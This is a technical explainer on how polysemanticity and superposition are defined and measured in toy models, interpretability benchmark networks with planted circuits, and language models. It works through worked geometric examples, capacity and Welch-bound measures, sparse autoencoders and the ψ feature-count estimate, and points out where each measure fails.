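# Measuring polysemanticity and superposition in interpretability benchmark models and in language models

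## What are polysemanticity and superposition, and why do they matter for benchmark models?

A neuron in a neural network is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features of the input. Superposition occurs when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions (the separate numbers that make up its activity), by assigning them overlapping directions. Both terms are used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a trained network computes its outputs by studying its weights and internal activity. Researchers often test their methods on small benchmark networks into which they have built a known algorithm. These networks may represent far fewer features per dimension than language models do. If so, a method that works on them may fail on the models people want to understand.

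### Neurons, the residual stream and features

Most current language models are transformers. For every token (a word or a piece of one), a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Two kinds of layer alternately read from this stream and add to it. Attention layers bring in information from other tokens, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) work on one token at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the stream at any depth as the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added.

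An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each of its hidden numbers separately. This function is often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each of these numbers is a neuron. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) typically reserve the word for coordinates that the architecture singles out in this way, and they call such a set of axes a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because one could rotate all its axes, adjust the weights that write to it and read from it to match, and get exactly the same outputs from the network. It therefore makes sense to ask whether an MLP neuron is polysemantic, but the question means little for the 37th coordinate of a residual stream unless somebody has deliberately given that coordinate a meaning, as the builders of some benchmark models do. Superposition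 can occur in either the MLP or the residual stream.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this mentions a dog". The usual model gives each feature a direction in the space of possible activations. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the directions and x₁, x₂ and so on are the strengths with which the features are present, the activation vector is the sum x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …

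The definition of a feature is less settled than the formula suggests. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the third, which they admit is slightly circular. One direction per feature is also an approximation. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, cite evidence that some language models arrange days and months in a circle, which takes two dimensions.

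### Why sparse features can share dimensions

A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions. If the directions may be slightly off perpendicular, the number that fit grows exponentially with n. A layer can therefore give a direction to many more features than it has dimensions, but reading along one feature's direction then also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. This error is called interference.

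How much error interference causes depends on how often the overlapping features are active together, and so on feature density, the share of inputs on which a feature is active. A sparse feature has low density. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two on/off features are stored in a single number. One feature raises the number by 1 and the other lowers it by 1. A readout with a ReLU recovers the first feature from the positive part and the second from the negative part. It fails only when both features are on, because they cancel and both are read as off. If each feature is on independently with probability p, the expected squared error is 2p². Storing the first feature perfectly and always reading the second as off gives an expected squared error of p. Sharing therefore gives a smaller error whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.01 the error is fifty times smaller.

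Small networks, at least, can learn such arrangements in training without having them built in. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

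The superposition hypothesis is that full-sized networks do the same thing on a large scale. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was very unclear what would generalise from their toy networks, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as a sparse sum of many learned directions, recover large numbers of interpretable features from language models. This is often cited as evidence for superposition, but Barez and colleagues note that it can happen without superposition too. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) also point out in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that most work on superposition has assumed features are sparse and uncorrelated, but features in real text are often correlated.

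### Polysemantic neurons with and without superposition

Polysemanticity and superposition are different properties, and a layer can have the first without the second. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, A and B. If A has the direction (1, 0) and B has (0, 1), each neuron represents one feature. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, as in Shi and colleagues' illustration, the first neuron's activation increases with A and decreases with B, and the second's increases with both, so both neurons are polysemantic. But the directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere and there is no superposition. Projecting the activation vector onto A's direction gives the exact value of A, whatever the value of B.

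An arrangement like this could help a layer compute. For example, xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, so a layer can multiply x and y using neurons that track their sum and difference. Someone who treated x and y as the features would call each of those neurons polysemantic.

A third feature cannot have its own orthogonal direction in the same two-dimensional layer. Shi and colleagues instead place three directions 120 degrees apart, so the overlap (the inner product) between any two is −0.5. If only A is active, with strength t, reading along the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, which leaves the correct value for all three features. If A and B are both active with strength t, each is read at half its true value. If all three are equally active, they sum to zero, and no readout can distinguish this from an input where no feature is active. Representing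 more features than there are dimensions in this way is called superposition, and it works as long as the features are sparse.

| Arrangement in two neurons | Feature directions | Overlap between features | Polysemantic neurons | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features on the axes | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 0 | none | no |
| Two features turned by 45° | (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) | 0 | both | no |
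| Three features at 120° | (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5 | both | yes |

Rotating a set of directions changes what each neuron responds to but not the angles between the directions, so Shi and colleagues, following Prieto and colleagues, define superposition in terms of the directions. They require that the features overlap and that a single decoder can recover every feature to within a stated tolerance. The second condition excludes layers that mix their features so that they can't be recovered. The definition also covers a few overlapping features in a wide layer, so showing that a layer holds more features than dimensions requires counting the features.

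In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so at least one neuron must represent several features, though others may represent only one, as a diagram in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) illustrates. But polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition, because they can have other causes, of which rotation is the simplest.

Incidental polysemanticity arises by chance during training. Lecomte and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, studied networks with at least as many neurons as features, so each feature could have had its own neuron. Random initial weights sometimes led two features to the same neuron, and noise or a penalty favouring sparse activity then kept them there.

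Dropout, a common training technique, switches off neurons at random, so a feature represented by a single neuron is lost whenever that neuron is off. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) explains redundant coding as a response to such unreliable neurons. A network can protect its features by spreading each of them over several neurons, which makes each neuron carry several features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) reports that dropout reduced the estimated number of features in small networks by up to half, and suggests that the redundant copies take up room that other features would have used. If both findings hold, dropout raises polysemanticity while lowering superposition, so a measure of one can't substitute for a measure of the other.

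According to Shi and colleagues, no one has yet measured how much each of these causes contributes to the polysemantic neurons of a trained model. It is also hard to tell whether two things are unrelated, because a neuron that seems to respond to both may be tracking one thing for which people have no word. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes a case that leaves little room for doubt, in which the features are independent random variables that do not interact in the process that generates the data. Experimenters can arrange this in a synthetic task but not in ordinary text.

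### Why benchmark models need superposition

Nobody knows the true algorithm inside a language model, so explanations of it can't be marked right or wrong. Researchers therefore test interpretability methods on models with a planted circuit, a known algorithm built into specified components of a network. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer. A later technique, Strict Interchange Intervention Training (SIIT), trains a network to follow a given circuit. An interpretability method passes the test if it recovers the planted circuit. However, a compiled Tracr model reserves a separate, perpendicular part of the residual stream for each variable of the program. In one example program, a single coordinate holds only the fraction of earlier tokens that were an "x". A method that examines one axis at a time will easily find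 that variable, but in a layer with superposition it would find a mixture. Its success on the benchmark could therefore come entirely from the tidy layout, in which case it would be almost no evidence that the method works on language models.

Lindner and colleagues recognise the general problem and ask readers to treat success on compiled models as "a minimum bar". They also compressed some of their models into fewer dimensions to introduce superposition. How serious the gap is probably depends on the method being tested. A sparse autoencoder is designed to separate overlapping features, so it has nothing to separate in a network without them. A method that only identifies which attention heads matter for a task doesn't need to separate features within a layer, so testing it on unrealistically clean layers is less of a problem.

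Builders can also be wrong about what kind of superposition a benchmark has. Braun and colleagues trained a small network with only 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features, as a test case for methods that decompose weights. The network did better than it would have by handling 50 features perfectly and ignoring the rest, so they concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. As Shi and colleagues recount, Bhagat and colleagues later showed that the target output also contained a linear mixture of the features, and that the network's advantage disappeared without it. Bhagat and colleagues' curves come from single runs, and they don't explain the full mechanism, but the original result no longer supports Braun and colleagues' conclusion.

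### Two meanings of "natural"

Asking whether a benchmark model resembles a "natural" network can mean comparing it with either of two networks. The first is a control with the same architecture and task, trained by gradient descent without a planted circuit. Any difference between the benchmark model and this control is an effect of planting the circuit. The second is a language model of similar size, which also differs in task and data. This comparison is meant to show whether the benchmark can stand in for the networks that interpretability is meant to explain.

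Benchmark models and language models may differ in how much superposition they have, and measurements by Bereska and colleagues suggest that they do. Compiled Tracr models and transformers trained from scratch converged on the same estimated number of features, 12 for reversing a sequence and 10 for sorting one. Compressing the models never raised the estimate above one feature per dimension before performance broke down. In Pythia-70M, a language model with about 70 million parameters, the same kind of estimate gave thousands of features for one early layer, many times the layer's number of dimensions.

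Bereska and colleagues think that feature density is the likely reason for the low numbers on the algorithmic tasks. Sorting a list uses much the same features on every input, so overlapping features would interfere nearly all the time, whereas text is full of properties that matter only once in many thousands of tokens. A Tracr model can therefore match its control perfectly and still be a poor proxy for a language model, because superposition isn't useful to either network on that task. Conversely, forcing a benchmark network to have as much superposition as a language model could produce a network that ordinary training on that task never would.

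Even "similar size" is an overstatement, because the compiled model for reversal has a residual stream of 45 dimensions, while Pythia-70M, a small language model, has roughly ten times as many.

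## How is superposition measured when the true features are known?

In a small enough experiment, researchers choose the features themselves, so they know how many there are and can read each one's direction from the trained weights. Most measures of superposition go back to one such experiment, a toy model by Elhage and colleagues that represented five features in two dimensions.

### The toy model and the matrix WᵀW

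The toy model takes a list of M feature strengths, f, and multiplies it by a matrix W to get a shorter activation vector, x = Wf, with N numbers. Column i of W, written wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. The model then tries to get the features back:

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so the model reads each feature along the same direction it used to write it. The vector b holds one learned constant, or bias, per feature. In the training data, each feature is zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error between f and f′, giving more weight to the more important features.

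Substituting x = Wf gives f′ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b), so the matrix WᵀW, which has one row and one column per feature, fully describes how the features share space. Its entry in row i and column j is the inner product wᵢ · wⱼ. The diagonal entries are squared lengths, about 1 for features the model stores and about 0 for features it drops. An off-diagonal entry is interference, the amount that feature j at strength 1 adds to the reading of feature i. Rotating the axes of the layer changes W but not WᵀW, so the matrix shows superposition regardless of whether individual neurons are polysemantic. Researchers can draw the same matrix for a compressed Tracr program.

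In Elhage and colleagues' model with 20 dense features and five dimensions, WᵀW had 1s on the diagonal for the five most important features and zeros everywhere else, so there was no superposition. Storing all 20 features without interference would require WᵀW to equal the identity matrix, which it can't do when there are more features than dimensions, because its rank is at most the number of dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a good arrangement of features as a low-rank approximation of the identity, with a small negative bias to offset the errors.

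The pentagon is small enough to write out in full. Five directions of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart in a plane, give this WᵀW:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| **2** | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| **3** | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| **4** | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 |
| **5** | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |

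If only feature 1 is on, at strength 1, the first column gives the five readings before the bias is added. The ReLU sets the two −0.81s to 0, but features 2 and 5 each still read 0.31 when they should read 0. The pentagon models trained by Elhage and colleagues learned a slightly negative bias to deal with this, and adjusted the lengths of the directions to compensate. For on/off features, a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45 give the correct readings. The active feature reads 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, and its neighbours read 0.31 × 1.45 − 0.45 = 0.

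### Features per dimension, dimensionality and capacity

The squared Frobenius norm of W, written ‖W‖², is the sum of the squares of all its entries, which is also the sum of the squared lengths of the feature directions. Each stored feature contributes about 1 and each dropped feature about 0, so Elhage and colleagues use ‖W‖² as a rough count of the stored features and N/‖W‖² as the number of dimensions per feature. The pentagon has 2/5 = 0.4 dimensions per feature, or 2.5 features per dimension. (ψ, for use when the features are unknown, is a similar ratio with an estimated count.)

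"Toy Models of Superposition" trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. The number of dimensions per feature did not fall smoothly as the features became sparser. It stayed at 1, then at 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity levels, where the features had formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, with each pair sharing one dimension.

An average can hide differences between features, so they also defined the dimensionality of a single feature:

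Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. The numerator is how strongly the model stores the feature, and the denominator is roughly how many features share its direction. In the pentagon the denominator is 1 + 2(0.31)² + 2(0.81)² = 2.5, so every feature has Dᵢ = 0.4. This equals the average because the pentagon is symmetrical, but other arrangements are less even. For example, five features in three dimensions can form a triangle in one plane and an opposite pair perpendicular to it. The average is then 0.6, but each feature in the triangle has 2/3 and each feature in the pair has 1/2. In trained toy models the values clustered at simple fractions like these.

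*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* defines the capacity of a feature as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

and sets it to 0 if the model gives the feature no direction at all. This looks different, but multiplying the top and bottom of Dᵢ by |wᵢ|² turns it into Cᵢ, as Shi and colleagues point out, so dimensionality and capacity are the same number. Each feature's capacity lies between 0 and 1, and the total over all features can't exceed N. The pentagon uses everything available, since 5 × 0.4 = 2. Multiplying the whole of W by a constant, or rotating it, leaves every capacity unchanged.

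If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, capacity is also the squared correlation between a feature's true value and its reading before the bias and the ReLU. The capacity of 0.4 for each feature in the pentagon therefore means that a linear readout along the feature's direction accounts for 40% of its variance, however sparse the features are. Capacity doesn't include the improvement from the ReLU.

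The sign of the interference does not affect Dᵢ either. Take four directions in a plane, arranged either as two opposite pairs on perpendicular axes or as a fan at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. Every feature has Dᵢ = 0.5 in both arrangements. But the toy model would do much better with the pairs, because when one feature is on, the only interference is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. In the fan, at least one other feature has an output of 0.71.

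### Comparing the overlap with the minimum possible

Another approach is to ask whether the directions overlap more than they have to. The largest absolute cosine between any two directions is a common summary, and for the pentagon it is 0.81. The Welch bound gives a value that no set of M directions in N dimensions can beat:

largest |cosine| ≥ √((M − N) / (N(M − 1)))

With M = 5 and N = 2, the bound is √(3/8) = 0.61. The pentagon's value of 0.81 is higher, but by this criterion the pentagon is still the best possible arrangement of five directions in two dimensions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues explain that a set of directions reaches the bound only if it is an equiangular tight frame, which requires every pair to have the same absolute cosine and the set as a whole to cover all dimensions evenly. The earlier arrangement of three directions at 120 degrees meets both requirements, but no set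 of five directions in a plane can. Ignoring sign, five directions are five lines through a point, and at least two of those lines must be within 36 degrees of each other, which gives an absolute cosine of at least 0.81.

The total squared overlap has its own lower bound, which is easier to reach. If all directions have length 1, this bound is M(M − N)/N, or 7.5 for five features in two dimensions. Shi and colleagues use the pentagon as an example of an arrangement that meets it exactly.

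All of this requires W. An ordinary trained network has no matrix with one column per feature, but if researchers can label inputs with the features they care about, they can estimate the directions. Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025), in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, did this for networks that process graphs, with labels such as "this node is part of a triangle". They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from the activations, and took its direction as the feature's direction. For the network's output classes they used the average activation of each class instead. They then stacked the K directions into a matrix and computed three numbers:

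- **Effective rank** estimates how many axes the directions really use. The singular values of the matrix describe how far the set of directions extends along each of its main axes. Dividing each by their sum gives shares pᵢ, and the effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). The pentagon has two equal singular values, so its effective rank is 2.
- **Features per effective axis**, which they call the Superposition Index, is K divided by the effective rank. For the pentagon it is 2.5.
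- **Welch-normalised overlap** compares the average squared cosine between directions with two reference values, the lowest possible average and the average for random directions. It is 0 at the minimum and 1 for random directions. The pentagon's average is 0.375, which is the minimum, so it scores 0.

Because the index divides by effective axes rather than by dimensions, a value above 1 doesn't mean that there are more features than dimensions. In one experiment, the four features were the presence of cycles of three, four, five and six nodes. The layer had 16 dimensions, more than enough for all four, yet the index was still above 1. In 88% of runs with one architecture, at least two of the four node-level directions had an absolute cosine above 0.9. Evidently, directions can crowd together even when most of the layer is unused. Pertl and colleagues attribute this to how such networks detect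 cycles, since detectors for different cycle lengths reuse many of the same short walks around the graph. The threshold for including a feature was also low, as a probe only had to reach an AUC of 0.60, where guessing gives 0.50.

### Where these measures fail

The Frobenius count assumes that every stored feature has a direction of length 1, but other lengths can work better in trained models. The pentagon that cancels its interference with squared lengths of 1.45 has ‖W‖² = 7.2, so the count is 7.2 even though the model stores five features. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a toy model that stored 160 very sparse features in 20 dimensions with an average squared length of about 1.40, which would give a count of about 224.

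The count can also be too low. Prieto and colleagues consider M features so strongly correlated that they vary in only N independent ways. A linear model can then reconstruct all M perfectly with ‖W‖² = N, and the formula gives exactly one feature per dimension no matter how large M is. They argue that interference between correlated features can help. In their models of word occurrence, the presence of "December" contributes to the reconstruction of "Christmas", which is usually correct. Real text doesn't have perfectly redundant features, but they note that a fairly small number of components often captures most of its variation, so this undercount is likely to matter outside toy data.

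Dᵢ doesn't change if all directions become longer together, but it can still mislead about a feature with a very short direction. For the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.000001, 0.000001), Bal reports that D₃ is 1 even though the third feature has almost no weight. However, Bal's formula uses wᵢ in the denominator instead of the original's unit vector ŵᵢ. The original formula gives a D₃ of about 2 × 10⁻¹², which is sensible for a feature with so little weight.

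The problem does exist in a narrower form. If the tiny direction is perpendicular to all the others, as (0, 0, 0.000001) would be in a layer with a third dimension, the original formula also gives exactly 1, so a feature the model has almost dropped looks the same as one with a dimension to itself. This is probably rare in practice, because capacity goes to 0 as a direction shrinks towards zero from almost any angle, as *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* notes. Looking at |wᵢ|² alongside Dᵢ, as Bal recommends, catches it.

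The missing unit vector may also have affected one of the paper's findings. In the model with 160 features, Dᵢ was about 0.08 for every feature, below the 0.1 cut-off Bal used to flag possibly dropped features. Since the features clearly had substantial weight, the paper describes a separate regime of "diffuse sharing". But the original Dᵢ is the paper's version multiplied by the squared length of the feature's weight vector, which is about 1.40 here. If the code matches the printed formula, the corrected value is about 0.08 × 1.40 = 0.11, which is above the cut-off and near the 0.125 that each feature would get from an even split of 20 dimensions, as in ordinary superposition with many features.

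Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, report that the distribution of Dᵢ can also depend heavily on a training setting, the constant by which they divided the network's output. Stopping training too early can look like superposition. When Bal gave a model 20 dimensions for 20 features, each present in 1% of inputs, 82% of the features counted as superposed after 1,500 training steps and none did after 8,000. Very sparse features appear in few training examples, so the model needs longer to separate them. Comparing a benchmark model with its ordinarily trained control therefore requires that both have finished training under the same settings.

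I think the most serious failure is a different one, and it affects nearly all of these measures at once.

 They are built from squared overlaps, and squared overlaps can't tell a usable arrangement from a useless one. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and gives three of its five features the direction (1, 0) and the other two the direction (0, 1). When one of the first three features is on, nothing in the activation vector indicates which. Yet the scores are close to the pentagon's:

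| Measure | Pentagon | Three features on one axis, two on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Features per dimension, ‖W‖²/N | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Dᵢ | 0.4 for all five | 0.33 for three, 0.5 for two |
| Total capacity | 2 | 2 |
| Effective rank | 2 | 1.99 |
| Features per effective axis | 2.5 | 2.51 |
| Welch-normalised overlap | 0 | 0.2 |
| Largest absolute cosine | 0.81 | 1 |
| Features a decoder can identify, one on at a time | 5 | 0 |

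The largest absolute cosine separates these two cases but fails with six features. A regular hexagon and two perpendicular bundles of three identical directions get the same value on every measure in the table except the last. The largest absolute cosine is 1 for both, because the hexagon contains opposite directions and the bundles contain identical ones.

### Counting recoverable features

Shi and colleagues propose counting the features that a decoder can recover. They score recovery by R², which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the feature's variance, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. They then fix a tolerance ε and look for the largest set of features that meets their definition of superposition and in which every feature has an R² of at least 1 − ε. The packing degree is the size of that set divided by N, the number of dimensions in the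 layer. A value above 1 means that the layer holds more recoverable features than it has dimensions.

The result depends on which kind of decoder is allowed. In the earlier example of two on/off features in a single number, a ReLU decoder recovers both with R² = 1 − p/(1 − p), which is 0.99 at p = 0.01. The best linear decoder has an R² of 0.5 at every p. At p = 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.05, the same layer therefore has a packing degree of 2 with the ReLU decoder and 0 with the linear one.

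The pentagon can misread features when two are active at once. With the lengths and bias that make single features read correctly, turning on features 1 and 3 together gives a reading of 0.45 for feature 2, which is off, and 0 for the two that are on. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a test for when such errors are avoidable. For each feature, add its k largest positive overlaps with other features to the absolute values of its k − 1 most negative ones. If the total is below the feature's own squared length for every feature, some choice of biases lets the ReLU decoder identify any set of up to k active on/off features. Otherwise, no choice does. For a pentagon of unit-length features, the total is 0.31 when k = 1, which is below 1, but 0.31 + 0.31 + 0.81 = 1.43 when k = 2, which is not. The pentagon therefore reliably supports only one active feature at a time.

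A decoder that knew the features were on/off could do better. The sum of directions 1 and 3 points the same way as direction 2 but is only 0.62 long, so the decoder could tell the cases apart by length. With unlimited precision, it could distinguish all 32 on/off patterns except all on and all off, which give the same activation vector. But its success would be little evidence of what the next layer of a network could read, and in a layer with many features, a small amount of noise would make it fail. A linear map followed by a ReLU is a more realistic choice of decoder for a transformer's MLP.

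Requiring success on every input is also stricter than requiring it on most. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example with 50 features in 25 dimensions, where every pair of directions has an absolute cosine of 1/7. Their test guarantees recovery for any three active features, but the decoder also correctly identifies six in a case they show. They prove that, for well-spread directions, the number of active features can grow almost in proportion to N if the decoder only has to succeed on nearly all random inputs, but only with the square root of N if it has to succeed on every input. A packing degree uses average error, so it belongs with the more lenient standard and means little unless researchers report how often the features are active.

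Recovery also has weaknesses as a measure. If two labels always occur together, one direction is enough to recover both, and the count goes up by two. Whether this correlated case should count as superposition depends on whether one regards the labels as separate features. Recovery also doesn't show that training contributed to the arrangement. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that a W filled with random numbers also allows recovery with high probability if few enough features are active. Researchers would need to compare a trained layer with an untrained one to show that the trained layer learned to store the features, and to change the features' values inside the network to show that later layers use them.

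A successful count is still strong evidence on the narrower question of whether a layer holds more features than dimensions. If researchers can name more than N distinct features and recover each one accurately from the layer's N activations on new inputs, the layer contains them in superposition, regardless of its weights.

Failing to find superposition is much weaker evidence than finding it. Shi and colleagues warn that a low score from a linear probe doesn't show that a feature is absent. In the example with two features in one dimension, a linear decoder never scores above 0.5 on features that a ReLU recovers almost perfectly. The list of candidate features may also be incomplete. In the toy model the list is complete by construction, so a WᵀW with no overlap between stored features does rule out superposition. In a network with a planted circuit, the planted variables are known, but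 training may have added other, unlabeled features. Finding eight recoverable variables in a layer with 20 dimensions would show only that the layer has at least eight features.

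## How is superposition measured when the features must be estimated?

Researchers must estimate a trained language model's features from its activations, the N numbers that a layer produces for each input, because the features and the matrix W of their directions are unknown. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Bereska and colleagues calculate ψ, the measure used in the results for compressed Tracr models, from the output of an SAE.

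### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is a network with one hidden layer, which researchers train to reproduce the activations of another network. Its hidden units are estimates of features, and possibly bad ones, so it helps to have a separate word for them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call them latents. An SAE with D latents, where D is usually much larger than N, first turns an activation vector x into D non-negative numbers:

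z = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

It then rebuilds the activation vector as a weighted sum of D learned directions, the columns of W_dec:

x′ = W_dec z = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_D d_D

Training minimises

‖x − x′‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_D|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, raises the loss as activations grow, so that only a few latents are active on most inputs. With more latents than dimensions, many combinations of latents can reconstruct the same x, and the penalty favours the sparse ones.

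The penalty also changes the size of the activations. Suppose every direction has length 1, and let r be the part of x that the other latents leave unexplained. The best value for an active latent is then zᵢ = dᵢ · r − λ/2. Every active latent loses the same amount, which is a larger proportion of a weak one. With λ = 0.1, two perpendicular features of strengths 1 and 0.1 get activations of 0.95 and 0.05, so the weaker feature's share of the total falls from 9% to 5%. (The appendix by Bereska and colleagues divides dᵢ · r by λ instead, which would mean that halving λ doubles every activation. That doesn't follow from the loss.)

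Bereska and colleagues tie the encoder and decoder weights, so each latent has the same direction in both, as in the toy model. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) let the two directions differ in their SAEs for a one-layer language model. They found three latents for base64 text, which encodes binary data as letters and digits, whose decoder directions were close together. The encoder directions were further apart, which reduced crosstalk between the latents.

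Untied weights make the scale of each latent arbitrary, because halving zᵢ and doubling dᵢ leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Bricken and colleagues therefore fix the length of every dᵢ at 1. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which uses SAEs trained on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, instead multiplies each activation by the length of its direction. Any measure that adds up activations, as ψ does, needs a convention for setting this scale.

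### From activations to ψ

To calculate ψ, researchers run the SAE on a large sample of inputs, add up each latent's activation over the sample, and divide by the total for all latents:

pᵢ = Σₛ |zᵢ,ₛ| / Σⱼ Σₛ |zⱼ,ₛ|

Here s runs over the inputs. A latent can have a large share because it fires often, because it fires strongly, or both. The entropy of the shares measures how evenly the activation is spread, and its exponential is the number of effective features:

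H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ, F = exp(H(p)), ψ = F/N

For example, suppose a layer has two dimensions and its SAE has four latents whose total activations are 400, 200, 100 and 100. The shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The entropy is 0.347 + 0.347 + 0.260 + 0.260 = 1.21, so F is about 3.4 and ψ is about 1.7. Four equally used latents would give F = 4 and ψ = 2. For the pentagon, an SAE with one equally used latent per feature gives F = 5 and ψ = 2.5, which matches the number of features per dimension.

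F is the number of equally used latents that would have the same entropy. Ecologists use the same formula for the effective number of species in a habitat, where a rare species should count for less than a common one.

F is better understood as an index of how many latents a layer uses and how evenly it uses them. Bereska and colleagues instead interpret it as the minimum number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. They cite Shannon's source coding theorem, but it is about the length of a code for a sequence of symbols and doesn't determine how many dimensions a set of features needs. Suppose four independent features with the shares above each have their own neuron in a four-dimensional layer. F is still 3.4, but the usual linear scheme needs four neurons to carry all four features without interference.

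Applying the same formula to the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix would be simpler than using an SAE, but it would show only how many dimensions a layer uses, not how many features share them. The eigenvalues give the variance along each of the layer's principal axes, so the result, like the effective rank, could never exceed N. For the pentagon, it would be 2.

Bereska and colleagues also tried to find latents that represent the same feature by analyzing the eigenvalues of a matrix of how often latents fire together. They abandoned the approach, arguing that this matrix, too, has a rank of at most N. That limit applies before the ReLU, when the latents depend linearly on the N activations, but not after it. For example, a single activation x that takes both signs can produce two latents, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), whose covariance matrix has rank 2. The analysis might therefore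 still help find duplicates.

### Tests on toy models

Bereska and colleagues tested ψ on 100 toy models, each compressing 20 features of decreasing importance into five neurons. The probability that a feature was zero ranged from 0.001 to 0.999 across the models. The researchers first calculated reference values from the models' weights. At this stage, the entropy measure and the older Frobenius measure, ‖W‖²/N, both had a correlation of 0.99 with the interference patterns in WᵀW.

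They then trained an SAE with 40 latents on 10,000 activation vectors from each model and tried to recover the reference values without using the model's weights. The Frobenius measure, applied to the SAE's weights, gave values between 0.1 and 0.7, while the reference values ranged from 1 to 4, and the two weren't linearly related. They attribute this to the L1 penalty, which changes the size of the weights. They also note that Elhage and colleagues never intended the Frobenius measure for general use. The activation-based measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values.

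This is good evidence that ψ can rank toy models by how much superposition they have. It is weaker evidence that ψ is accurate for any one model, because a measure that always gave half the true value would still have a correlation of 1. The models also covered almost the whole range of sparsity, which makes a high correlation easier to get than among models that differ only slightly. Every feature in the toy data was zero or positive, which hides a problem that arises when features can be negative.

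The correlation held in most of the other settings tested. It fell when the penalty was very strong, when the SAE had too few latents for the features, and when it had so many that it split single features among several latents.

### Dictionary size and feature splitting

An SAE's dictionary is the set of directions it learns. F lies between 1 and D, the size of the dictionary, so ψ can't exceed D/N. Bereska and colleagues usually train SAEs with four latents per neuron, which can't give a ψ above 4 however many features the layer has. A larger dictionary raises this limit but may create more latents than there are features. The researchers compare this to measuring a coastline, whose measured length increases as the ruler gets shorter.

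The test for a stable value of F used networks trained on sparse parity. Each input contained 12 bits and a signal that selected one of three groups of four bits, and the network had to say whether the number of 1s in the selected group was odd or even. The networks had 64 hidden neurons, and the dictionaries had between 0.5 and 16 times as many latents as that. F levelled off as the dictionary grew when λ was 0.1 or above, but kept growing over the whole range when λ was 0.01. When λ was 10, the penalty suppressed the features altogether.

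The plateau suggests that F reflects something about the network when the penalty is strong enough. But F still depends on the choice of SAE, and Bereska and colleagues say that absolute counts vary with it. It is also harder to know when to stop enlarging the dictionary for a language model, because nobody can bound the number of meaningful features.

Bricken and colleagues described this growth in language models and named it feature splitting. Their SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64 text. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three. One responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to base64 that encoded ordinary text. The SAE with 16,384 latents had many more.

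If a latent with share p splits into m equal parts, the entropy rises by p ln m, so F is multiplied by mᵖ. If every latent splits into three equal parts, F triples. In the example with four latents, splitting only the largest into three raises F from 3.4 to 5.8 and ψ from 1.7 to 2.9, even though the layer has not changed.

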